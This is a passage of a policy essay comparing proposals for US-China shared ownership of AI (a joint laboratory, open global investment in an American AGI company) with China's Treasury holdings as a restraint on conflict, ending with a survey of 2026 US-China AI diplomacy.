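The boldest proposal is for the United States and China to run a joint AI laboratory. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, suggested that it have one American and one Chinese chief executive. The two governments would control it equally and take equal shares of its profits through taxes.

The following month, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) described the design in more detail. The lab would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would put their AI spending into it. It would build a single model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models about equally, because a country with 10,000 times as much computing power could run 10,000 times as many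 copies.

An AI model is software, so the United States could give China a copy without losing its own. If both countries always had the best model, neither could use it to dominate the other. But a promise to share would not guarantee this, since either country could secretly build a better model and share a worse one. Goldstein and Salib think a joint laboratory would solve this problem as long as it stayed ahead of every other developer.

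Profits are a minor part of the plan for a joint laboratory. The laboratory would mainly reduce what either country could gain, because a country gains less from AI that its rival also has. China's Treasuries, by contrast, could restrain Beijing only by increasing what it would lose from a hostile act.

Goldstein and Salib compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start might reasonably run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race, so cooperation makes the most sense when the countries are level. Goldstein and Salib concede that a leader has reason to race harder if each step ahead is worth more than the last, which could happen if AI-driven growth funded still better AI. A US government that believes it is well ahead therefore has little reason to merge its best AI company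 with a Chinese one.

### Shares in an American company

The plan in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would rely on ordinary shares instead. One or more companies, probably American, would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. They would sell shares to people and governments around the world, including strategic rivals. In one version, a single country could own up to 20 percent.

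A large share of a company's profits need not bring much control over it. In Bostrom's example, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, but shares with ten or 1,000 votes might be reserved for founders and for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. Suppose the company issued 900 million one-vote shares, 90 million ten-vote shares and 10 million 1,000-vote shares. A country that bought 200 million of the one-vote shares would get 20 percent of the profits but less than 2 percent of the votes.

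Bostrom expects open ownership to give rivals an alternative to resentment, sabotage or an all-out race. The rivals' political and business elites could invest too, which would give them a personal reason to oppose hostile acts. Investors everywhere would also resist an American attempt to seize the company. But he writes that such participation is at present "certainly not enough to make U.S. rivals abandon their own AGI efforts", though it might make those efforts a little smaller or less urgent.

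Other schemes resemble Intelsat, the consortium that built a global satellite network from the 1960s. Member countries held shares and votes roughly in proportion to their investment and their use of the satellites. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on this model, but the proposal's main aims are to give one international project a monopoly on AGI and to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Intelsat never had a monopoly, because the Soviet Union and its allies set up a rival network.

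Some proposals leave China out or leave the details open. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a partnership between companies, the US government and its allies, partly because adversaries might find such a partnership less threatening than a purely American project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists commitments to share AI's benefits as one possible way for the United States and China to avoid war, but treats this as an open research question.

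Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, instead expect each power to deter the other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects, through anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. That threat doesn't depend on shared ownership, which would weaken it because a saboteur would be damaging its own property.

### How AI stakes compare with Treasuries

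| | China's Treasuries | Shares in an American AI company | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a loss | Automatic if China sells fast; otherwise a freeze | Automatic after sabotage or a blockade of Taiwan; otherwise a government order | Either government pulls out |
| Can the host cancel the stake? | Yes, by a freeze or default | Yes, by seizure, special taxes or moving the best work elsewhere | Only partly, since each country has the model |
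| How fast can the owner leave? | Days, or years if it wants a good price | Probably months for a very large stake | It can't sell, but it can walk out with a copy |
| Who bears the loss? | Mostly the Chinese state | State funds and private investors | Both governments |
| Is there an ordinary reason to hold it? | Yes, a cheap renminbi | Yes, profit, but both governments restrict such investment | Hardly any beyond security |
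| What could a hostile act gain? | Usually a concession; over Taiwan, much more | Possibly lasting military superiority | The same, if a secret project succeeds |

#### Sabotage would cost the saboteur

Suppose the company is worth $2.5 trillion and China owns 20 percent, a stake of $500 billion. If a Chinese cyberattack on its data centres cut the company's value by a fifth, China would lose $100 billion even if Washington did nothing. The same attack would probably not affect the price of Treasury bonds. AI shares would also fall if China blockaded Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, whereas Treasuries might rise as investors looked for safety. The best argument for AI shares as a restraint is that they would automatically lose value after some of the acts each side most fears.

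But the other shareholders would lose $400 billion in that cyberattack, and a government that mainly wanted to set the United States back might accept losing $100 billion of its own to do so.

A country that owned shares in the company could also lose money by competing with it. On January 27, 2025, the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value as investors reacted to DeepSeek's new model. A country that owned 20 percent of Nvidia would have been almost $120 billion poorer on paper. A loss like that might make a government hesitate to build a rival model, as Bostrom hopes, but Nvidia's shares recovered within months, and China still had DeepSeek.

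#### Seizing the company or copying the model

Treasuries are a poor hostage by Williamson's test, because the United States would gain by refusing to pay. Foreign stakes in an AI company are worse, because a government that seized the company would get its technology as well as the investors' money.

Without openly seizing anything, Washington could impose a special tax, order foreigners to sell, or move the most valuable research into a secret government project and leave shareholders with the rest. Bostrom recognizes that huge profits would make an AGI company a tempting target, especially if people blamed it for their lost jobs.

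He suggests several safeguards. Treaties could protect investors, and the company could keep some data centres and intellectual property abroad, where Washington could not easily reach them. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys to data centres in the United States. Suppose nine countries each had a key and the machines needed fresh messages from at least four of them to keep running. It would then take at least six countries acting together to shut the machines down if Washington broke its promises.

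This would give the foreign owners a hostage of their own, but it is hard to imagine both sides accepting it. China could not count on the nine to act if most of them were American allies. If most were friendly to China, Washington would have given its rivals the power to switch off computers that the US military might depend on.

American law gives foreign shareholders some protection. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue. But these protections may not help against a freeze, which leaves ownership unchanged. Agreements between governments can be weaker still. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep working together on atomic energy after the war. But Congress ended that cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb.

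*Open global investment comparisons and critique* reports that Bostrom has also replied that strong demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the United States to keep its financial promises. This may be true of investors in general, but China, the investor that matters here, appears to have moved many of its bonds out of American custody.

A joint laboratory has a different weakness. If China has a copy of the model and the computers to run it, Washington can't take them away, so it can't threaten China with their loss. That secure access may still make China feel safe enough not to attack. But the laboratory could then threaten to withhold only future models, and that threat would weaken as each country learned to build its own.

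#### Leaving early

About $1 trillion of Treasuries changes hands on a typical day, so a large owner can find buyers quickly. China would need much longer to sell a $500 billion stake in one company, about eight months if investors traded $30 billion of the company's shares a day and China accounted for a tenth of that. An owner of more than 5 percent of a listed American company must normally disclose the stake and report large changes to it, which might give Washington some warning. China could avoid disclosure by spreading its shares among funds that seem unrelated, much as it may have spread its bonds among custodians.

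A rule against selling would make the stake a better hostage, but a government that worried about a freeze would be reluctant to buy something it couldn't sell when relations worsened.

The joint laboratory has no shares to sell, but a country could withdraw its researchers, who would take what they knew with them. Goldstein and Salib welcome such leaks because they want both countries to advance together, but the leaks would also reduce what a country would lose by leaving.

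#### Who would feel the loss

Most of China's Treasuries belonged to the government that would decide whether to attack. Under Bostrom's plan, the owners could include sovereign wealth funds, companies and millions of individuals. He sees this as an advantage because wealthy and well-connected investors can influence their governments.

The record gives only weak support for the hope that private holdings abroad will restrain governments. American investors' losses from Beijing's tutoring ban caused no serious dispute, and rich Russians' yachts and bank accounts in the West did not stop the invasion of Ukraine. Private owners probably have more influence over a tax or a trade rule than over a decision to go to war.

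Ownership would also be lopsided. If China bought 20 percent of an American company and Americans got nothing similar in China, only China would have new assets at risk. The United States would lose little by breaking the deal except its reputation with other investors. A more balanced plan would also open Chinese AI companies to American owners, but those owners would need to trust Beijing to respect their property.

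#### A reason to buy

Nobody had to negotiate a peace plan to get China to buy Treasuries, which is one reason the holdings grew so large.

AI shares have some of the same appeal, since investors in both countries would buy them for profit if their governments allowed it. But both governments see foreign money in AI as a way for a rival to gain influence or technology. The joint laboratory would not offer even a profit, and it would require governments to pay for it and successful companies to give up their independence. Intelsat was easier to start because its members all wanted to make international telephone calls.

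A stake without an ordinary motive may also be harder to keep. A government that bought AI shares only to keep the peace would face criticism at home whenever their price fell, as the Chinese government did over its dollar holdings.

### What a $500 billion stake could deter

Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that China owns the $500 billion stake and considers stealing the company's designs to help its own AI industry. The theft has a 50 percent chance of bringing Chinese companies $200 billion in extra profits, an expected gain of $100 billion. Beijing thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Washington will detect the theft and cancel the stake, an expected loss of $200 billion, so it holds back. It would go ahead only if it thought the chance of losing the stake was below 20 percent.

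Now suppose China could use the designs in a secret military project that offers lasting superiority over the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues call the extreme version a "strategic monopoly", in which one state overturns the nuclear balance and its rivals can't defend themselves against it. Chinese leaders might value lasting superiority at $20 trillion, roughly a year of China's output, if they would put a price on it at all. Even a 10 percent chance of success would then be worth $2 trillion.

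| | Commercial prize | Lasting military superiority |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the act succeeds | $200 billion | $20 trillion |
| Chance of success | 50% | 10% |
| Expected gain | $100 billion | $2 trillion |
| Stake | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Chance of losing the stake | 40% | 100% |
| Expected loss | $200 billion | $500 billion |
| Result | China holds back | China goes ahead |

In the military case, China goes ahead even though it is certain to lose the whole stake. The stake would deter it only if the project had less than a 2.5 percent chance of success.

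Fear could produce the same result. If China believed that the United States was about to gain a strategic monopoly, it might attack American data centres to prevent that, and it would count avoiding that disaster as a gain. It would also doubt the value of its shares, since a country with such power could decide whether to pay its shareholders. If China already saw a 70 percent chance of losing its $500 billion stake, an attack that made the loss certain would cost it only 30 percent of that in expected value, or $150 billion.

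### Could the stake grow with the prize?

Bostrom's supporters can reasonably reply that a company that develops AGI would not stay at $2.5 trillion. If it became worth $50 trillion, China's 20 percent would be worth $10 trillion, far more than the $2 trillion China could expect to gain from the secret project. Treasuries can't grow in this way, because they pay a fixed amount however rich the United States becomes.

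This would change the result even if China didn't fully trust the United States. Suppose Beijing saw a 70 percent chance of losing the $10 trillion whatever it did. Hostility that made the loss certain would still cost Beijing an expected $3 trillion, so Beijing would hold back. The stake would fail to restrain Beijing only if Beijing thought that chance was above 80 percent.

The United States might well refuse to pay a rival $10 trillion. It would be powerful enough to do so, and the payment would be far harder to defend to American voters than interest on Treasuries. The value of military superiority would probably also rise with the AI company's success, since the same AI could run factories and design weapons. If that value rose from $20 trillion to $100 trillion, a 10 percent chance of military superiority would be worth $10 trillion, as much as the entire stake.

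The safest conclusion is that AI shares could restrain a rival while AI is mainly a profitable business, but would become less reliable as AI became decisive in war. Bostrom offers the plan chiefly as a way to reach superintelligence with less conflict, and expects other forms of government to be needed afterwards. But the dangerous period could begin before the company has made its shareholders rich.

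### Could a joint laboratory shrink the prize?

The joint laboratory would deal better with the military problem. If both countries had the same model and about the same computing power, a secret project would have to overtake the laboratory before it brought any advantage. Suppose this cut the project's chance of success from 10 percent to 2 percent. The expected gain would fall to $400 billion, less than the $500 billion stake China would be certain to lose, so the stake would be enough to deter it.

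But sharing a laboratory could also improve a secret project's chances. The secret team would start with the world's best model and everything its country's researchers had learned at the laboratory. It would need only a small further advance, perhaps from military data that the laboratory never saw. A country that had put most of its computing power into the laboratory would struggle to respond.

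Deliberate stakes therefore work only if each country can detect the other's secret projects. Goldstein and Salib argue that the best models will need large, conspicuous industrial sites, and that the two countries would have to monitor only the very best systems. They point to New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear forces, because the same data centre can run a shopping website or train a military model, and more efficient training methods could make a dangerous project smaller.

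If inspections worked that well, the two countries might not need the joint laboratory, because they could agree to limit their separate projects and use the inspections to verify compliance. Goldstein and Salib reply that neither would accept limits on something so useful, since AI, unlike a missile, also cures diseases and creates wealth. A joint laboratory would let both countries keep these benefits. That is an advantage over disarmament, but it doesn't make the two governments any more willing to share.

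Security and speed are also concerns. Bostrom doubts that an international project with staff from many countries could keep its models from being stolen before they were safe to release, and thinks it might move too slowly to stay ahead. A joint laboratory that fell behind would be worse than useless, since each country would spend heavily on it while relying on a national project for its own safety.

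According to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objects that open investment would reward the founders and early investors of companies that have made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that it might be wrong to punish people financially for following the existing rules, and that higher taxes would be compatible with the plan. Selling new shares to China would also give an AI company money to develop AI faster, which could intensify the race. If China bought existing shares from other investors instead, this would have much less effect.

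### A shared fear of accidents

The record of 2008 is more encouraging for stakes when both governments want to avoid the same danger, as they did with the collapse of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. AI might present a similar danger if a system escaped human control. Bostrom suggests that if racing became overwhelmingly likely to cause such a disaster, rivals might slow down and rely on a project in which they owned shares. The shares would make it easier for a country to stop racing, because it would still receive part of the profits.

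That is probably the most realistic use of an AI stake. It would compensate a government for doing something it already had a strong reason to do, rather than restrain one determined to win. Even so, the profits might not be enough, because China would depend on an American company for a technology it considers vital to its security, just as it depended on American custodians before 2022.

### US–China AI ties in late 2026

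Many Americans and Chinese already own part of each other's AI industries through the stock market. Many Americans hold shares in Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which all develop AI models. Chinese investors held $344.5 billion of American shares in June 2025, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that a bet on the American stock market is now largely a bet on AI. If a third of those holdings were in companies closely tied to AI, that stake would be about $115 billion.

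Nobody designed these holdings to prevent conflict, and their owners can sell most of them quickly. The holdings also mix AI with other businesses, so an American who buys Alibaba shares is mainly buying a stake in an e-commerce business.

The US government has a small interest in China's AI industry through its 25 percent cut of Nvidia's H200 chip sales there. That income depends on the sales rather than on what Chinese companies do with the chips, so Washington would get nothing if those companies became more successful by using Chinese chips instead.

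Research ties are stronger. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) found that American and Chinese researchers worked together more than researchers from any other two countries, including on AI safety, although their governments cooperated much less. Joint research spreads knowledge, but it doesn't give either country a financial asset to lose.

Both governments have been making direct investment harder. In April 2026 Chinese regulators told several private technology companies to refuse American money unless the government approved it, according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026). Reuters reported that these companies included the AI start-ups Moonshot and StepFun, and that regulators had decided on similar limits for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

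Days later, on April 27, Chinese regulators prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents, and ordered the companies to unwind it. Zhou (2026) writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first time China had publicly blocked a foreign takeover in AI under its 2021 investment rules. American investors in Chinese AI now have a recent example of how a government might impose a loss on them.

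The United States has been no more welcoming. Since January 2025 it has barred Americans from some private investments in Chinese AI. A 2024 law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or have it banned, and ByteDance ended up with just under 20 percent of a new joint venture. That is close to the most that Bostrom's example would let one country hold, but Washington arranged it to reduce Chinese influence, not to create a shared interest.

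At their summit in May 2026, the two governments agreed to create a Board of Investment to discuss investment issues and a Board of Trade for non-sensitive goods, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The investment board could in principle consider AI shares, but limiting the trade board to non-sensitive goods suggests that the governments would rather start with less sensitive areas.

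The United States and China's direct talks on AI are about safety. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September they announced a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Elon Musk had proposed before the September meeting that leading companies in each country test the other country's models before release, but that experts thought a sweeping deal unlikely.

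Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda for the next meeting on November 10. It included methods for testing advanced models and ways to keep humans in charge of them, but no shared ownership or profits. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" but expected the countries to keep competing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A runner who thinks he is ahead in Goldstein and Salib's footrace would behave the same way.

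After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Each government can keep that promise without giving the other any share of its technology.

Outside advisers have mostly encouraged this narrow approach. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical advice that excluded discussion of export controls and Chinese access to American models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own safety work and shares selected information about threats. Both proposals avoid the hardest problem with AI stakes, which is trusting the other country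 with something valuable.

They also give up the restraint that a stake might bring, since a government can ignore a warning or stop answering the phone without losing money. But in 2008, the most useful result of China's stake in American mortgages may have been the calls between Paulson and Beijing, and the new channel would allow similar calls about AI without either country buying anything.
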